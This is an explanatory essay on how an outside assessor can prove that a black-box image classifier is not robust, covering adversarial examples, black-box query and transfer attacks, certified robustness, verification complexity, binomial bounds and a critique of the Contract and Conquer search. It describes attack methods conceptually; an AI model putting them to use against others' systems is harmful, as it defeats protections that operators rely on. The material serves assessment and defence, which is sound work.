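# Proving that a black-box model is not robust, and what such a proof is worth in assessment and compliance

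## What does it mean for a model to be non-robust, and what can an outsider see?

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that gives a picture one label from a fixed list. People judge classifiers mostly by their accuracy, the share of ordinary pictures they label correctly. Robustness is whether the label stays correct when someone deliberately makes a small change to the picture. A classifier can have very high accuracy and very poor robustness, whether it sorts images, speech, text, network traffic or program files.

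The best-known example of a non-robust model comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). GoogLeNet, a neural network that labels photographs, labelled a photograph of a panda "panda" with 57.7% confidence. Goodfellow and his colleagues then shifted the image's pixel values up or down by .007 on the network's input scale, which matches the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. The picture looked the same to a person, but GoogLeNet now labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

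To choose the shifts, Goodfellow and colleagues computed whether raising each value in the image would increase or decrease the network's error (the list of these slopes is the gradient), then moved the value in the direction that increased the error. They used a weighted sum to explain why such small shifts are enough. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of n input values and the weights have an average size of m. Moving every value by ε in the worst direction changes the score by ε × m × n. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so with an average weight size of 0.01, a shift of 0.007 per value moves the score by about 10.5. Random noise of the same size changes the score much less because its effects largely cancel. Neural networks are not weighted sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave enough like them for the same explanation to apply. Other researchers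 attribute the errors to features that predict the label well but mean nothing to a human viewer.

The problem is old and persists today. A taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by the US standards agency NIST (2025) traces early cases to 1988, to spam filters in 2004, and to deep neural networks in 2013. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, October 2026) showed that subtle changes to an image can still make commercial models, including GPT-5, Gemini-3.5-Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, describe a scene that is not in the picture.

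### The definition, and the distance it depends on

Chistyakova and Pautov (2026), in *Contract And Conquer*, state the usual definition compactly. Write T(x) for the label that a model T returns for an input x. Suppose that T(x) is correct, and fix a radius δ greater than zero. An input x′ is an adversarial example for T at x if

T(x′) ≠ T(x) and ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ δ.

Any wrong label counts. The model is robust at x, for that radius and distance measure, if no such x′ exists. A targeted example, which must produce one particular wrong label, is harder to find.

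The double bars denote a norm, a rule that turns many changes into one number. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. On a scale where each value runs from 0 to 1, switching one value of an image from 0 to 1 gives a distance of 1 under both norms. Raising all 150,528 values by 4/255 gives an ℓ∞ distance of only 0.016 but an ℓ2 distance of about 6.1. An ℓ∞ limit therefore permits a faint change everywhere, while an ℓ2 limit restricts the combined change, which the searcher can concentrate in one place or spread out. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) explains that an ℓ2 distance of 1.0 could change one pixel by 255 brightness steps, 100 pixels by 25 steps, or 1,000 pixels by 8.

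To decide which radii count as small, most research follows the conventions of the public leaderboard of robust models described in *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020). For CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes, the ℓ∞ radius is 8/255, or about 0.031, and the ℓ2 radius is 0.5. For ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in a thousand classes, the ℓ∞ radius is 4/255, or about 0.016. The true label of x′ must still be that of x, but the formula doesn't check this, so researchers pick a radius at which they expect it to hold. If the model's label changes at an ℓ∞ distance of, say, 0.3, that may only show that the picture has become hard to recognise, and it is no evidence against a claim of robustness at 0.031.

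*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) criticises these conventions, arguing that changes of 8/255 are unrealistically strong because even simple detectors catch nearly all of them. Real attackers may also ignore norms. NIST describes a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, in which researchers went through 4,600 samples that the system had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial ones. Attackers had made these by cropping, masking or blurring images, without using optimisation. Many such edits fall far outside the usual radii. Croce and colleagues call robustness in a small ℓ∞ ball a necessary but not sufficient notion. This limitation matters less to an assessor who wants to show that a model is *not* robust, because failing a necessary condition is enough.

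### What an outsider can see

The provider supplies a model and answers for its compliance, and the assessor tests it. Goodfellow and colleagues had white-box access to GoogLeNet, so they knew its weights and could compute the gradient exactly. NIST defines white-box attacks broadly, as attacks made with full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture, and notes that their main use is to test a system against the worst case. An outside assessor often has only black-box access, which means they can send inputs and read outputs, much as a paying customer can through a web interface. NIST uses "gray-box" for the range in between, for instance when someone knows the architecture but not the weights.

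Black-box access varies in how much it reveals. Under soft-label access, the model returns a score for every class, and the label is the class with the highest score. Under hard-label access, it returns only the label. The difference is large in practice. Suppose a slight change to the panda image lowers the score for "panda" from 0.577 to 0.561. An assessor with soft labels learns that the change was a step in a useful direction, while an assessor with hard labels sees "panda" both times, and will keep seeing it until the image crosses the boundary to another class.

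How does one look for an adversarial example without a gradient? The literature sorts the methods into three families.

Score-based search needs soft-label access and works by lowering the score of the correct class. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) describes two common approaches, gradient estimation and random search. In gradient estimation, the searcher sends an image, sends it again with a tiny random change, and compares the scores. The difference gives the slope in one direction, and enough directions together approximate the gradient that white-box access would provide. In random search, the searcher tries a change and keeps it only if it lowers the correct class's score. Measuring the slope separately for each pixel value would take over 150,000 queries for a single ImageNet image, so practical methods use random directions or change whole blocks of pixels together to reduce the number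 of queries.

Decision-based search needs only hard labels. The earliest method, the Boundary Attack, takes random steps along the border between the right label and a wrong one, rejects those that do not help, and gradually approaches the original image. Later methods such as HopSkipJump estimate the direction of the border and need fewer steps. Estimates of the number of queries required differ widely. NIST reports that recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000, whereas *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives a figure of up to tens of thousands, all highly similar, a pattern that a provider can learn to recognise. The estimates probably differ partly because searchers differ in how close to the original they want to get. When Chistyakova and Pautov allowed about 500 queries per image against an ImageNet classifier, the established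 hard-label methods changed every label, but the altered images lay on average between 0.18 and 0.55 from the originals in the ℓ∞ norm, more than ten times the customary radius.

In transfer-based search, the searcher trains or borrows a surrogate model that imitates the black-box model, computes adversarial examples for the surrogate with full access to its gradients, and tries them on the target. This often works because different models tend to learn similar decision boundaries. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) singles out these methods because they require no interaction with the target while the example is being constructed, and Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy obtained many of their results this way. An assessor still needs one query at the end to check whether the example works, which depends on how vulnerable the target is and how well the surrogate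 matches it.

### Certified robustness, and the question turned round

None of these searches, in its usual form, is guaranteed to find an adversarial example that exists, so finding nothing shows only that this particular search failed. The provider's remedy is certified robustness, a mathematical guarantee that no adversarial example exists within the radius around an input. Exact methods determine whether one exists, but in 2019 Cohen and colleagues knew of none that scaled beyond moderate-sized networks. Conservative methods scale better, but they may fail to certify an input even where the model is robust.

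Randomized smoothing was the first certification method to scale to ImageNet. It wraps the original model in a new, smoothed model, which adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of the input, classifies them all and returns the most frequent label. If that label has a probability of at least p (above one half) under noise with standard deviation σ, then no change to the input with an ℓ2 norm below σ × Φ⁻¹(p) can alter the answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the certified radius is about 1.16. The guarantee covers only the smoothed model, so the original may still be fragile.

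Providers often do without certification, partly because it is slow. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies and 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet picture. Predicting its label without certifying it took 100 copies and 0.15 seconds, but that is still 100 runs of the network where an ordinary model needs one. *LipNeXt* (2026) calls the computation needed for such certification prohibitive and notes that it has limited most evaluations to at most 1,000 images.

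Accuracy also falls when a model is made more robust. In the experiments of Cohen and colleagues, raising the noise from the level suited to a radius of 0.5 to the level suited to a radius of 3.0 cut accuracy on unaltered ImageNet pictures from 67% to 44%, and only 12% of pictures were both correctly classified and certified at the larger radius. Models hardened by other means lose accuracy as well. *VanillaBench* (2026), which compares robust models with ordinary ones, reports an average loss of 12 percentage points against the best ordinary model, or about 7.6 against an ordinary model of matching architecture.

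Certification has also tended to require special architectures, except for smoothing, which works with any network. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) reports that the best deterministic guarantees in the ℓ∞ norm still come from a small convolutional network called CNN-7, except at larger radii. *LipNeXt* loosens this limit by extending another kind of deterministic guarantee to networks with a billion parameters, but a provider with a finished product would have to rebuild it. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, judge that certification is still far from ready for wide deployment. Chistyakova and Pautov expect developers to look for alternatives. A medical or content-moderation service would face the drawbacks of certification on every ordinary input and see the benefit only under attack.

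That leaves many models with no certificate, and an assessor's failed searches prove little. In March 2026, Chistyakova and Pautov therefore asked the converse question of how to guarantee that a given black-box model is not robust. Pautov (2026) repeated the question that May in a talk also called *Contract And Conquer*. Both the paper and the talk linked it to emerging rules such as the EU AI Act. The paper's answer is a transfer-based search with a proven limit, under stated assumptions, on the number of rounds it needs.

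### Two tools: a limit on slopes and a limit on luck

Work on this question relies heavily on two mathematical tools. One is the Lipschitz bound, which limits how fast a model's scores can change as its input changes. A model has Lipschitz constant L, measured in the ℓ∞ norm, if moving the input by a distance d never changes any class score by more than L × d. A bound on the gradient gives such a constant, because the change in a score between two inputs is the sum of the small changes along the straight line between them. If the slope along that line never exceeds L, the total change cannot exceed L times the line's length.

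Suppose a model gives "panda" a score of 0.70 and the runner-up 0.20. Over a distance d, the slope limit L allows the first score to fall by at most L × d and the second to rise by at most L × d, so the label can change only if 2 × L × d is at least 0.50. If L is 5, d must be at least 0.05, so no adversarial example exists within 8/255 (about 0.031). If L is 20, the required distance drops to 0.0125, so the slope limit alone cannot rule out an adversarial example within 8/255, though there may not be one.

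Finding a useful L is the hard part. Multiplying the limits of successive layers gives a valid L, but it can be far too large. Ten layers that can each double a change give a constant of 1,024, even if the network as a whole never amplifies a change by nearly that much. An outsider who finds two inputs 0.01 apart whose scores differ by 0.2 knows that L is at least 20, but no finite number of queries can rule out a steeper slope between the points tested. To get an upper bound, an assessor needs to know how the model works inside, or to bound a model they built themselves. Chistyakova and Pautov's March paper takes the second approach and bounds the gradients of the surrogate.

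The other tool is a statistical one, the exact binomial lower bound, named after Clopper and Pearson. Suppose an assessor runs n independent trials, each with the same unknown probability p of success, and k succeed. The observed share k/n may exceed p by chance, and the bound allows for this. At one-sided 95% confidence, it is the value of p at which k or more successes would occur with a probability of exactly 5%. At any lower value, that many successes would be even less likely. The bound exceeds the true p in at most 5% of uses, whatever p is.

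If a model's success rate is p, the chance of n successes in n trials is pⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the guaranteed minimum rate, p = 0.05^(1/n), which is 97.0% for 100 out of 100 but only 74% for 10 out of 10. For 90 out of 100, the minimum is about 84%. A single success in 100 trials proves that success is possible but guarantees a rate of just 0.05%. The common textbook approximation based on the normal curve would give a minimum of 100% for 100 out of 100, which is too high.

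In a robustness test, a trial consists of drawing an input at random from a stated population, such as all the pictures in a test collection that the model classifies correctly, and running a fixed search on it. The trial is a success if the search finds an adversarial example within the radius. The share of successes, k/n, is the attack success rate, which describes one search on one sample. The bound also applies to the vulnerability rate, which is the share of the whole population that has an adversarial example within the radius, whether or not anyone has found it. Since the search may have missed some, the true rate can be higher than the bound. But the 97.0% no longer holds if the assessor picks pictures that look easy to attack, or keeps drawing until the tally looks impressive.

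## What counts as a proof that a model is not robust, and why would anyone need one?

A model is robust at an input x if no input in a given region around x is an adversarial example. A single adversarial example in that region, called a witness, therefore proves that the model is not robust at x, and other people can check it by querying the model. Proving robustness takes far more evidence because it requires ruling out every input in the region. Within the customary ImageNet radius of 4/255, each of the 150,528 values in an 8-bit picture can move up or down by as many as four brightness steps, which leaves nine settings per value and roughly 10^143,640 possible pictures.

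To check the proof, the other party needs only x and x′ from the assessor. They confirm that no value differs between the two by more than the radius, then send x′ to the model. If nobody has yet established that the model labels x correctly, that takes one more query. It doesn't matter whether the assessor found x′ by a rigorous method, by luck or by a method they keep secret.

*Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2020) describes a user who gets a classifier from a provider they have no particular reason to trust and wants to test it on their own kind of data. One query shows whether the classifier mislabels a given input, but finding out whether a small change would make it err may take many more. As an extreme case, the paper considers models that label every point in the plane 0 except for a single point labeled 1. However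 many points the user queries, they may miss that one, so no finite number of queries can establish that a region doesn't contain it. Someone who knows where the point is can prove it exists with one query.

### Hard to find, easy to check

The same imbalance appears even when the searcher can see the whole network. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions in which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, though finding that proof may take a very long time. The hardest questions in NP are called NP-complete, and a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every question in NP.

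*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) argued that neural network verification is NP-complete. The problem is to decide whether any input within given linear limits makes a ReLU network produce an output within given linear limits. The units of a ReLU network leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Non-robustness in the ℓ∞ norm fits this form, because the input limits are the radius around x and the output limits require a particular wrong class to score higher than the right one, with a separate question for each wrong class. An input that meets both sets of limits is a witness, and it is a short proof that the answer is yes because anyone can run it through the network and check the output.

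To show that finding one can be hard, Katz and colleagues turned logic puzzles into networks. A 3-SAT puzzle lists conditions such as "A or B or not C" and asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, one ReLU unit is enough to compute

1 − max(0, 1 − A − B − (1 − C)),

which is 1 when the condition holds and 0 when it fails. A network that adds up the results for n conditions outputs n exactly when all of them hold. A fast general method for deciding whether a network can produce a given output would therefore solve every such puzzle.

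*Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired gaps in the original proof. If A, B and C may take values between 0 and 1, setting them all to 0.5 satisfies every condition. The network therefore needs extra units to rule such values out, but the units in the original construction let 0.5 through. Katz and colleagues also assumed, without proof, that a witness is short enough to write down. Sälzer and Lange proved that whenever a witness exists, there is one whose length grows only moderately with the size of the network and the property. For ordinary image files, a witness is obviously short enough, since an ImageNet input of the usual size takes about 150 kilobytes uncompressed. They also showed that the problem stays hard for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output.

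These results concern the worst case. Each ReLU unit either passes its input on or blocks it, so a network with 300 units has up to 2^300 combinations, about 2 × 10^90. Katz and colleagues nevertheless proved several properties of 45 networks of that size, built for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, because many of the units did not matter. But no known method gives a short proof for every robust case. If one existed, the complexity classes NP and coNP would be equal, which few complexity theorists expect.

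The rules of VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verification tools, treat a claim that a property is violated differently from a claim that it holds. Each tool receives a network, a property and a time limit, and reports either that the property holds or that some input, a counterexample, violates it. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) explains that a correct answer of either kind earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and a timeout earns nothing. The organisers usually do not know the right answer beforehand, so when tools disagree, they run the reported counterexample and accept the violation only if that input does violate the property. They do not ask for proof from a tool that reports "holds", although they would like to require it in the longer term. Until then, a mistaken "holds"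 can go unnoticed if no competitor finds a counterexample.

In 2026 the organisers also tightened the check. Earlier competitions had allowed a small numerical tolerance in the input limits, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another earned credit for a counterexample slightly outside those limits. Now the input must meet the limits exactly, and the organisers compute the output with a fixed version of the software. If the output misses the required value by no more than 0.0001, the tool keeps its points, but its counterexample does not count against tools that answered "holds". An assessor needs to be just as careful with the radius. A change of 0.0314 does not disprove a claim of robustness at 8/255, because 8/255 is about 0.03137.

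The results of the competition's main track suggest that finding violations is also easier in practice than proving their absence. The winner, α,β-CROWN, found 1,182 violations and proved 1,982 properties. SuperSimple, in ninth place, found 85% as many violations (1,007) but proved only 27% as many properties (544). These ratios are rough because SuperSimple took part in 17 benchmarks and the winner in 24, but N2v shows the same pattern over 21 benchmarks, with 1,045 violations and 632 proofs. Reporting violations without good evidence hurt a tool's score. Agate, an early prototype, had 955 results that were wrong or lacked a counterexample, and it finished with zero points.

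The tools in the competition can read the network's weights, but an assessor with black-box access cannot. The assessor can still check a witness as the organisers do, by running the model on it.

### Four claims that are easy to confuse

Research on black-box attacks uses "proof" and "guarantee" for several different claims, and an assessor who confuses those claims may promise more than the evidence supports.

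The simplest claim is that a particular input is a witness. An ordinary successful attack may already have produced one, but a reported "success" may only mean that the label changed. When Chistyakova and Pautov tested their own method on a ResNet-50 classifier for ImageNet with hard labels, it succeeded on all 100 images, at an average ℓ∞ distance of 0.153. That is nearly ten times the customary radius of 4/255, so changes of that size do not refute a claim of robustness at that radius. To show that an attack has produced a witness, the assessor must provide the original input, the altered one and a stated radius that covers the difference. Others can then check the claim without having to trust the assessor.

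A guaranteed search, such as the one by Chistyakova and Pautov, will return a witness within a known number of rounds if certain assumptions hold. Their proof assumes, among other things, that the surrogate reproduces the black-box model's labels with some confidence on all the inputs used to train it, and that the search finds an adversarial example for the surrogate in every round. An assessor knows in advance how long the search could take, which they would not know with an ordinary attack, but they learn nothing about a particular model until they run the search. No search can find a witness where none exists, so if the model is robust at x, at least one of the assumptions must fail. If the search does return a witness, that witness proves the model is not robust at x whether or not the assumptions hold.

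A proof can also establish that misclassified inputs exist without presenting one. In *Certifiable Black-Box Attacks with Randomized Adversarial Examples*, Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2023) add random noise to an altered picture many times, count how often the model errs, and compute a minimum probability that it will err on a fresh draw. If it errs on all 1,000 draws, that minimum is 99.7% at 95% confidence. Unlike a single misclassified input, such a result shows that the fault covers a whole region, so the provider can't fix it by blocking one picture. But the conclusion carries a small risk of error, nobody can confirm it with one query, and it proves non-robustness at a given radius only if enough of the noisy pictures fall within that radius.

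Each of these claims concerns a single starting picture. A lower bound on the vulnerability rate, the share of inputs that have witnesses, describes the model across the inputs its users give it. That bound depends on the assessor having drawn the inputs at random. Anyone can check 100 witnesses by querying the model, but they can't tell from the queries whether the assessor drew the 100 pictures at random or picked the easy ones.

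### Bounds from above and from below

Researchers usually report rates as robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the model labels correctly and that have no adversarial example within the radius. Ordinary errors therefore count against it too. If the population for the vulnerability rate is the correctly classified inputs, then

robust accuracy = ordinary accuracy × (1 − vulnerability rate).

Suppose a model labels 90 of 100 test pictures correctly. An attack finds witnesses for 50 of those, and a verifier certifies another 25. Robust accuracy on the 100 pictures is then at most 40%, because 10 were mislabeled and 50 have witnesses, and at least 25%, because 25 have certificates. The remaining 15 are undecided. A better attack may lower the upper bound and a better verifier may raise the lower bound, but an attack cannot raise the lower bound, no matter how many times it fails.

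The gap between provable robust accuracy and accuracy under attack can be narrow. One model on RobustBench, the public leaderboard, has a provable robust accuracy of 32.24% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and attacks reduce its accuracy to 32.64%, leaving only 40 pictures in every 10,000 undecided. However, the model classifies just 44.73% of unaltered pictures correctly.

Wider gaps can make it impossible to say which of two models is more robust. Ladner and colleagues give figures for two networks trained to be certifiable on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255. The verifier had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 pictures. For the standard network, it certified 66.04% of pictures and ran out of time on 6.58%, so robust accuracy lies between 66.04% and 72.62%. For a wider version, it certified 60.28% and ran out of time on 14.33%, a range of 60.28% to 74.61%. The standard network has the higher certified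 figure, but the wider one may be more robust.

An assessor needs only the upper bound to refute a claim. In the example with 100 pictures, a provider who claimed 45% robust accuracy on that test set would be wrong, while a claim of 30% would be neither proved nor refuted.

Upper bounds on robust accuracy can fall a long way when someone tries a different attack. RobustBench runs AutoAttack, a fixed set of white-box and black-box attacks, on each model, and also accepts results from attacks tailored to a particular defence. AutoAttack alone gave the Stable Neural ODE model a robust accuracy of 71.28% at a perturbation size of 8/255. Adding adversarial examples computed on a related model lowered it to 64.20%. RobustBench therefore lists the "best known" robust accuracy, which could still fall for any model without a certificate proving an equal lower bound.

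### If nearly every model fails, why prove it?

One serious objection is that proving an ordinary image classifier is not robust adds no information. Such classifiers almost always fail at the customary radii, so an assessor could predict the result without sending a query. On the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10, as of April 2026, the ordinarily trained model classifies 94.78% of unaltered images correctly but has a robust accuracy of 0.0% at a radius of 8/255.

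The objection also applies to models built for robustness. The best one on that leaderboard has an ordinary accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71%, so at least 21% of the pictures it labels correctly have adversarial examples. For CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes, the best model on RobustBench has an ordinary accuracy of 75.22% and a robust accuracy of 42.66%, so at least 43% of its correct answers are vulnerable. If "not robust" means only that some test picture has a witness, it is true of every model on both leaderboards. Such a test can't help anyone choose between the best and worst models, and a regulator who applied it would have to reject them all.

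I think the objection succeeds against that bare verdict.

It is much weaker against a proof that states the radius, the rate and the cost, because these differ widely between models and an assessor cannot assume them.

The radius matters because a model that fails at 8/255 may not fail at 1/255, and smaller changes are harder for a person or a filter to detect. Expecting a model to fail in general also doesn't provide a witness at a particular radius. On an undefended ResNet-50 classifier for CIFAR-10, Chistyakova and Pautov's hard-label search changed the label of every test picture with about 291 queries each, but at an average distance of 0.061, nearly twice the customary 8/255. The method can use leftover queries to look for a closer example, and the distance it reaches is more informative than its success.

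A buyer comparing models would want to know the rate as well as the verdict, because two models can both fail to be robust and still have very different rates. At 8/255, all of the ordinary model's correct answers on CIFAR-10 are vulnerable, whereas known attacks break about a fifth of the best model's.

Who could exploit the weakness depends on how much work an attack takes. The leaderboard's attacks can use a model's gradients, so a robust accuracy of 0.0% does not show how much work an outsider would need to do. Chistyakova and Pautov also tested an established score-based method, Square Attack, on an undefended vision transformer for ImageNet. With 500 queries per picture and a very generous radius of 0.25, it found adversarial examples for only 26% of the pictures, while their own method found them for all of the pictures at an average distance of 0.144. Both tests used the same model,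 so an assessor who had run only Square Attack would have badly underestimated how easily an outsider could fool it.

Proof is most useful when a provider claims that a model is robust, because otherwise failure is already expected. Published claims of this kind have a poor record. Croce and colleagues note that AutoAttack measured lower robustness than almost all the evaluations in the original publications. Four defences near the bottom of the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, all published as ways to make models robust, have robust accuracy between 0.00% and 1.35% at 8/255. Their ordinary accuracy is between 89% and 94%, so a customer who tested them only on unaltered pictures would have seen nothing wrong.

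A claim has to be specific before anyone can refute it. Suppose a provider states that its model has at least 70% robust accuracy at 8/255 on a named collection of pictures. An assessor draws 100 of them at random and counts 45 failures, some because the model mislabels the original picture and the rest because the assessor has found a witness. At 95% confidence, the model fails on at least 36% of the collection, so its robust accuracy is at most 64%, which refutes the claim. If the provider had said only that the model was "robust", it could have disputed the same result by arguing about what the word meant.

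## Can a search be guaranteed to find an adversarial example?

To refute a specific claim, an assessor has to find witnesses by querying the model. Trying every picture within the radius would find a witness if one existed, but nobody could finish such a search. Chistyakova and Pautov designed a search, Contract and Conquer, with a proven limit on the number of rounds it needs. The proof is sound, but its assumptions already imply that the model is not robust, so an assessor learns much less from the limit than the word "guarantee" suggests.

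The method has a forerunner in *Model Mimic Attack* (2024), in which Lukyanov, Perminov and colleagues, including Pautov, asked whether an outsider can provably find an adversarial example with a finite number of queries. Their search uses knowledge distillation, which means training one model to reproduce another's outputs. The assessor trains a surrogate on the black box's scores, finds an adversarial example for the surrogate, and tries it on the black box. If it fails there, the assessor adds it to the training data with the black box's scores and trains a new surrogate, which should now match the black box on that point.

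Lukyanov and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, this search succeeds after a finite number of rounds. They argue that infinitely many points in a bounded region cannot all stay far apart, so two must eventually be close enough that what the surrogate has learned about one also holds for the other. The proof doesn't give the number of rounds, and the geometric argument alone allows it to be enormous. An ImageNet region with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.125 has room for 3^150,528 pictures that are all at least 0.125 apart, because each value can keep its original level or move 0.125 above or below it. The proof also needs soft labels, and Lukyanov and colleagues wrote that adapting it to hard labels would take significant changes.

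Contract and Conquer removes both limitations. It shrinks the region it searches, which forces successive points closer together, and its proof uses only the black box's labels.

### The search, step by step

The assessor starts with a picture x that the black box labels correctly and a radius δ.

1. Draw 10,000 pictures at random from a separate collection, keep the 299 closest to x, and ask the black box to label them. Together with x, they make a training set of 300.
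2. Train a surrogate on these labels. Chistyakova and Pautov used ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, and trained it for 100 passes through the data.
3. Use the surrogate's gradients to look for an input within the radius that the surrogate labels wrongly. The attack in the paper, MI-FGSM, takes three steps. Each step moves the values of the picture in the direction that increases the surrogate's error, taking the directions of earlier steps into account.
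4. Send the result, z, to the black box. If the black box gives z the same wrong label as the surrogate did, stop.
5. Otherwise, add z and the black box's label for it to the training set. Measure how far z lies from the previous round's point (in the first round, from x), multiply that distance by a factor t slightly below 1, and allow the next attack to move no further than this from z. It must also stay within δ of x.
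6. Return to step 2.

Suppose δ = 0.125, t = 0.99, and the first attack lands on the edge of the region, 0.125 from x. The second point must then lie within 0.12375 of the first. If it is only 0.05 away, the third must lie within 0.0495 of the second. The search therefore narrows around its latest failed point, which may be far from x and from any witness.

In practice the assessor runs ten attacks per round from different random starting points, which uses ten queries. If the search succeeds before using all its queries, it starts again with a smaller radius to look for a closer example.

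### The lemma and its proof

Lemma 3.4 in the paper by Chistyakova and Pautov makes three assumptions about the surrogates, which must hold in every round:

- **Fit.** The surrogate gives every point in its training set the label that the black box gave it. Half the gap between its highest and second-highest scores there is more than a fixed number ε.
- **Slope.** Moving an input by a distance d within the region changes none of the surrogate's scores by more than γ × d. This is the Lipschitz bound introduced earlier, with γ as the constant.
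- **Attack.** The attack finds an input in the current, shrunken region that the surrogate labels wrongly.

If all three hold, the search reaches an adversarial example for the black box no later than round n − 1, where n − 1 is the smallest whole number that satisfies

n − 1 ≥ ln(ε/(δγ)) / ln t.

To see why, let z₁, z₂, z₃, … be the points found in successive rounds. The first lies at most δ from x, the second at most tδ from the first, and the third at most t²δ from the second. In general, zⱼ lies at most t^(j−1) × δ from the point before it. Because t is below 1, this distance eventually falls to ε/γ or less, and the formula gives how many rounds this takes.

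Suppose that by round 24, with ε = 0.1 and γ = 1, z₂₃ and z₂₄ are at most 0.0992 apart. The new surrogate's training set includes z₂₃. Say the surrogate gives z₂₃ a score of 0.60 for "gibbon" and 0.38 for the runner-up. No score can change by more than 0.0992 between the two points, so at z₂₄ "gibbon" still scores at least 0.50 and every other class at most 0.48. The surrogate therefore labels both points "gibbon". By the Fit assumption, the black box also labelled z₂₃ "gibbon", and by the Attack assumption, that label is wrong for z₂₄. The black box had therefore already mislabelled z₂₃.

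So the witness is a point that the assessor queried one round earlier. The algorithm as printed could miss it, because it stops only when the black box and the surrogate give the same wrong label. If the surrogate had predicted "lemur" for z₂₃ and the black box had labelled it "gibbon", the algorithm would have recorded a failed transfer and continued. An assessor should stop at any wrong label from the black box. This problem cannot occur with only two classes, because there is only one possible wrong label.

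The lemma requires only hard labels from the black box, rather than soft labels, because its conditions on margins and slopes apply to the surrogate, whose scores the assessor can read.

### How many rounds the limit allows

Chistyakova and Pautov give t = 0.99 and δ = 0.125 but report neither ε nor γ, so nobody can calculate the limit for their experiments. If ε = 0.1 and γ = 1, the limit is ln(0.8)/ln(0.99) = 22.2, which rounds up to 23 rounds. If γ = 10, the limit is 252 rounds, and each further tenfold increase in γ adds about 229 rounds.

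Most of the experiments had a limit of 500 queries per picture. The initial labelling uses about 300 of these, and the remaining 200, at ten per round, are enough for 20 rounds, which is too few even for γ = 1. Using one query per round would allow 200 rounds, enough for γ = 1 but not for γ = 10.

γ cannot be much smaller here, because the surrogate would be too flat to attack. At x, half the gap between its top two scores exceeds 0.1, so an attack that moves at most 0.125 can change the label only if γ is above 0.1/0.125 = 0.8. Twenty rounds are enough only if γ is below about 0.98. With ε = 0.1, the limit therefore fits the budget only for surrogates with γ between 0.80 and 0.98. For other values of ε, this range scales in proportion to ε.

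Chistyakova and Pautov note that γ is finite because they build the surrogate from layers with bounded slopes, but the formula needs a numerical value. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, point out that computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard. The simple upper bound, which multiplies the slope limits of successive layers, was of little use for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. In the ℓ2 norm, it was about 40 orders of magnitude above the lower bound they measured on real pictures, and it was around 10^27 even before training.

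The formula takes the logarithm of γ, so even γ = 10^27 gives a limit of only 6,209 rounds. By then, however, successive points would have to lie within 10^-28 of each other, which is far too small a difference for the number formats that neural networks normally use.

Networks for larger pictures also tend to be steeper. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) studied the sum of the absolute slopes of a network's training error with respect to every input value, which matters for small ℓ∞ changes. They proved that, before training, this sum grows with the square root of the number of input values for many standard architectures, and found experimentally that the growth persists after ordinary training. An ImageNet picture has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 picture. If γ follows the same pattern,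 it is seven times as large for ImageNet, which adds about 194 rounds.

An assessor also can't determine γ by measuring the first surrogate, because in the lemma γ covers the surrogates of all rounds, including those not yet trained. The assessor could know γ by using a type of network whose slope limit is fixed in advance, but a flatter surrogate would be harder to fit to the black box's labels with a clear margin, and harder to attack.

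### The assumptions already contain the conclusion

Suppose the black box gives the correct label, "panda", to every input within δ of x. Then there is no adversarial example to find in that region, so at least one assumption behind the guarantee must be false.

If the surrogate continues to satisfy Fit and Slope, the Attack assumption fails. Each failed point enters the training set with the label "panda". The surrogate must then label that point "panda" with a clear margin, and because its slope is limited, it must also label everything within ε/γ of that point "panda". This makes ε/γ a certified radius for the surrogate around its training points. Once the search region has shrunk to that size, no attack on the surrogate can succeed inside it.

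The three assumptions can therefore all hold beyond the limit only if the black box has already mislabelled something, so accepting them means accepting that the model is not robust at x. No finite search can be guaranteed to find an adversarial example without an assumption of this kind, because a model may be wrong only at a single point that no query hits.

With ε = 0.1, δ = 0.125 and γ = 10, the limit is 252 rounds for t = 0.99, 24 for t = 0.9 and only 4 for t = 0.5. A smaller t shrinks the region faster, which makes the Attack assumption, that the surrogate still has an adversarial example inside the region, much harder to satisfy. The lower limit therefore doesn't mean that a witness is proportionally easier to find.

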